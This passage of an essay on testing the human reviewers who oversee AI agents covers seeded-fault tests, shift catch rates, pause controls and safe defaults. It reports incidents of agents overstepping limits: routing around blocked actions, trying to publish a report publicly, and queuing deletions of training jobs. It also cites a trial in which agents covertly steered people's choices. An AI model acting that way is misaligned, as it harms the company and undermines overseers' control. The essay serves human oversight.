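| 23 | 2 | 5% | 13% | 59% |
| 40 | 5 | 4% | 16% | 79% |
| 100 | 17 | 4% | 27% | 99% |

A test with forty faults is a reasonable compromise for many teams. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults meets the minimum but will usually fail even the longest of these tests, so a failed test means only that the company has not yet shown the reviewer is good enough. The company also has to set the test's length in advance and limit retakes. A reviewer who catches 75% of faults and takes the 11-fault test ten times has a 35% chance of passing at least once.

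A reviewer's results at two in the afternoon can't show how the same person performs at four in the morning. Testing ten reviewers on 40 seeded faults each takes 400 faults, and testing them both early and late in a shift takes 800. A company that can't manage that many could combine the results of everyone who works nights. That would show whether the night shift meets the minimum on average, but not which of its reviewers do.

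Adding sound cases also makes the test more precise. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures sensitivity (d′) with a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 sound cases, the error falls to 0.16. Sound cases are easier to find than faulty ones because the company can reuse old requests that it knows were harmless.

### Bringing the night shift up to 75%

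The company in the example could add a second check at night. What matters is the share of the substitute's misses that the second check catches:

share needed = (minimum − catch rate) / (100% − catch rate) = (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 50%

If the second check catches half of the misses, the night shift reaches 75%. If it catches a quarter, the night shift reaches only 62.5% and fails.

A second check that catches half of all faults may catch far fewer of the ones that the substitute misses, so the company has to test it on those. The company should also aim for a check that catches more than half of them. Catching half would bring the night shift to exactly 75%, and a shift at that rate would pass the 40-fault test only 4% of the time, even though it meets the minimum. Catching four-fifths would bring the night shift to 90%, the same as the day shift.

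Postponing risky night requests could also work. If 70% of them can wait for the day reviewers, the catch rate for requests made at night rises to 78% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50). This assumes that the requests that can wait are as likely to be faulty as the others, and that the day reviewers still catch 90% with the extra work.

The substitute could also be stricter. In Gan and Gan's model, people who detect 50% of errors while wrongly stopping 5% of sound work would detect 79% if they wrongly stopped 20%. That many false alarms might be intolerable during the day, but at night the main drawback may be that some sound work waits until morning. In the long run the company should train the substitute or find a better one. Meanwhile, either of these measures could start tonight.

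### Limits on requests, and what a substitute needs

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, while English mammogram readers showed no clear decline over a long batch, so no single cap on how many requests a reviewer handles in a row suits every kind of review. A company can find its own cap by plotting the catch rate against the number of requests already answered, and setting the cap before the rate falls below the minimum acceptable level. A cap won't be enough if reviewers miss too much even when they are fresh.

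A company should also decide beforehand how long the queue of requests above the cap may get before it pauses the agents. The Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) notes that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that a person had to review, the reviews would take almost two years at that pace. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

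Yu and colleagues, who studied the GitHub reviewers, suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. This takes little effort, but a long run is weak evidence of carelessness. If a reviewer correctly refuses 3% of requests, about one in five stretches of 50 requests will contain no refusals. Their more useful suggestion is to show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed alongside the defects later found in the code.

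Substitutes should take the same test as regular reviewers, on the same system, before they work alone. Gan and Gan propose borrowing from the rules for nuclear operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test, and supervised work for anyone who has done too little. They would require enough practice to sustain a given catch rate, rather than a fixed number of hours. The case for this depends on how fast the skill fades, which nobody has measured for people overseeing AI agents. If substitutes lost 10% of their capability each month without practice, those who had only just passed would fall below the required level within a month, and they would have to start 37% above that level to still meet it after three months (1 / 0.9³ = 1.37).

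A substitute also needs the written handover most, because they have the least knowledge to fill the gaps. The form Ana used for Carla would be enough.

### Stopping the system, and what happens when nobody answers

If a reviewer can't stop the system, spotting a fault doesn't prevent the harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The agent's run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. The reviewer may have needed that time to understand what was happening or to find someone with the authority to act. Either way, faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

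The company should provide a way to pause an agent without losing its work, because a pause is easier to justify than a shutdown that destroys the work. Anyone on duty should be able to use it without calling a manager or proving that something is wrong. Restarting the agent can require a second person. The company can test this with an unannounced drill in which a harmless agent misbehaves, preferably when a substitute is on duty, because a substitute is least likely to know how to pause it.

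If nobody answers an agent's request for approval, the agent shouldn't go ahead. This rule reduces the need to have a reviewer always on duty. Gan and Gan note that an organisation that can safely delay a decision or suspend a service may need little or no human checking capacity in reserve. But waiting can take up a lot of time. According to a company report quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, sessions with Claude at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. A company losing that much time will be tempted to approve requests automatically after ten minutes, and then any faulty request that arrives while the reviewer is asleep will go through.

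Delay can be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through changing a live database may leave it unusable. For such tasks, the company has to choose a safe state beforehand, such as the last working version, and the software should return to it if nobody answers. Blocking a single command may not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues point out that automated monitors usually block individual actions, and agents then keep looking for a way around the block. An unanswered request should therefore pause the part of the task that depends on it.

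The company should list in advance which actions need a second check because they can't be undone. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked both. Anthropic also designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch to another mode or run the command personally.

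The second reviewer should look at the action itself before reading the agent's argument for it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it is a good reason to include some persuasive but wrong proposals among the seeded tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which also leaves evidence of whether the recommendation changed their minds.

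### Why seeded tests are hard to run well

A reviewer who recognises a planted fault as a test can catch it without judging the request properly. If reviewers recognise 30% of the planted faults and catch 60% of the rest, they will score 72%, although they catch only 60% of real faults. Planted faults are easy to recognise if they are cruder than real ones or unrelated to the agent's current task. The company could avoid this by reusing the agent's own past mistakes with the details changed. It should also ask reviewers from time to time to guess which requests were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their scores are too high.

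Even convincing fakes can inflate the test results. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting faults also makes faults more common. If 2 in every 1,000 requests are faulty and the company adds 20 fakes, reviewers will meet faults about 11 times as often. Like radiologists who see more abnormalities, they may catch a larger share of the real faults too. This benefit probably lasts only as long as the tests do. A company that tests its staff for a month before an audit and then stops would report a higher catch rate than its reviewers now achieve.

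The results apply only to the kinds of fault that were seeded. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but coding agents are known to write code that passes its tests and doesn't work. If the seeded faults included no such code, those developers would look more reliable than they are.

The added work depends on the job. Someone who answers 200 short requests a day could complete 40 tests in two working weeks if 2% of the requests were fakes. Someone who reviews ten large code changes a day, at half an hour each, would need 200 working days at the same rate. For that kind of work, the company has to plant faults more often or combine the results of several people. It also has to reveal a fake as soon as the reviewer has answered, so that colleagues don't spend an afternoon investigating it.

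Staff may well object to secret tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that a company could later use the data in performance evaluations. Reviewers should know that planted requests occur, though not when. Before the tests begin, the company should state in writing how it will use the results.

### Who already tests their reviewers

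Other fields besides airport security already test people in this way. Medical laboratories in the United States, for example, must analyse samples whose results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let Apollo Research test their automated monitors with planted attacks, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who were not the company's own reviewers.

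Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that without a structured testing process, people may review an AI system's output poorly or not at all. It also says reviewers should have the authority and independence to challenge the system. It is a good starting point for an auditor, who could ask to see the test results for the weakest shift.

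### The cost

The tests take fairly little time when requests are short. If a company writes 40 new seeded faults each quarter, at an hour each, and ten full-time reviewers spend two minutes on each one, the total is about 53 hours, or roughly 1% of the reviewers' working time. Improving a weak night shift takes much more. In Gan and Gan's model, organisations with the two weaker automated checks already kept enough skill for staff to detect at least half of all errors during a disruption, so guaranteeing that level added no cost. For the organisation with the best check, the guarantee added about 15% to the total cost of errors and upkeep.

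A company that can't afford good reviewers at night can stop its AI agents from taking risky actions during those hours. This delays some work, but nobody has to stay up to review it. A small company with only one reviewer can do the same during holidays, and can use an automated check where a larger company would use a second person.

The objection is strongest when the stakes are very low or very high. Seeded tests are unnecessary for an agent that sorts holiday photos. When the stakes are very high, a minimum catch rate of 95% requires a reviewer to catch 59 faults in a row, which a reviewer with a true catch rate of 97% would manage only 17% of the time. If missing even one fault in 20 would be unacceptable, it makes more sense to forbid the action or make it reversible than to keep looking for a reviewer who can pass.

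### Scores and blame

A reviewer may miss a fault because the screen hides the important part of a command, or because it is the ninetieth request of the night. Blaming the reviewer would then be unfair and would leave the problem in place. Giving the same faults to several people helps to distinguish problems with the reviewer from problems with the conditions. If reviewers miss 30% of faults on average and their misses are independent, the chance that at least nine out of ten miss a particular fault is about 1 in 7,000. When nearly everyone misses a fault, the company should examine the fault and the screen before the reviewers. If one reviewer keeps missing faults that colleagues catch under the same conditions, training that reviewer makes more sense.

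The minimum applies to the shift, so a failed test should first count against whoever designed the shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Punishment would distort the test results, because frightened reviewers would refuse more requests to be safe and warn one another about the test items. Reviewers should also be able to challenge a test item, since the person who planted the supposed fault may have been wrong about it.

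This doesn't fully answer the objection. A reviewer who still falls short after the company has fixed the screen, the workload and the training will have to give up the duty and may lose pay. That will feel much like a punishment, even if the company calls it a safety measure. The company can soften it by offering other work at the same pay, but it can't let people keep reviewing regardless of what they miss.

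### Petrov's freedom to doubt

The requirements here set out what every reviewer must check and be able to do, but leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Stanislav Petrov reported a computer's attack warning as a false alarm, although his protocol told him to rely on the computer. A uniform procedure that dictated the conclusion might have made every officer report an attack. Under these requirements, anyone on duty could act on a doubt, including an officer who would never have broken a rule to do so.

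A reviewer who is unsure about an agent's action should be free to stop it without anyone else's approval, but should need a second person to approve an irreversible action that an automated check has blocked. This works because stopping an AI agent is usually safe. Petrov had no safe choice, since reporting a false alarm or dismissing a real attack could each have been disastrous.

A report form with room for uncertainty might have helped Stanislav Petrov. He could have reported five launches on the satellite system, nothing on radar and no known cause, instead of a malfunction he wasn't sure of. His superiors would have learned more from that than from a confident guess, even a correct one.

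Part of the objection remains, because reviewers score well on seeded tests by catching known kinds of fault, and Petrov faced an alert he had never seen. A standard test might not have shown the value of his knowledge of the warning software. A company that chooses reviewers only by test scores could lose people like him. It can keep a few specialists on the roster and give them time to follow up their suspicions, but it can't test whether they would recognise a fault that nobody has thought of yet.
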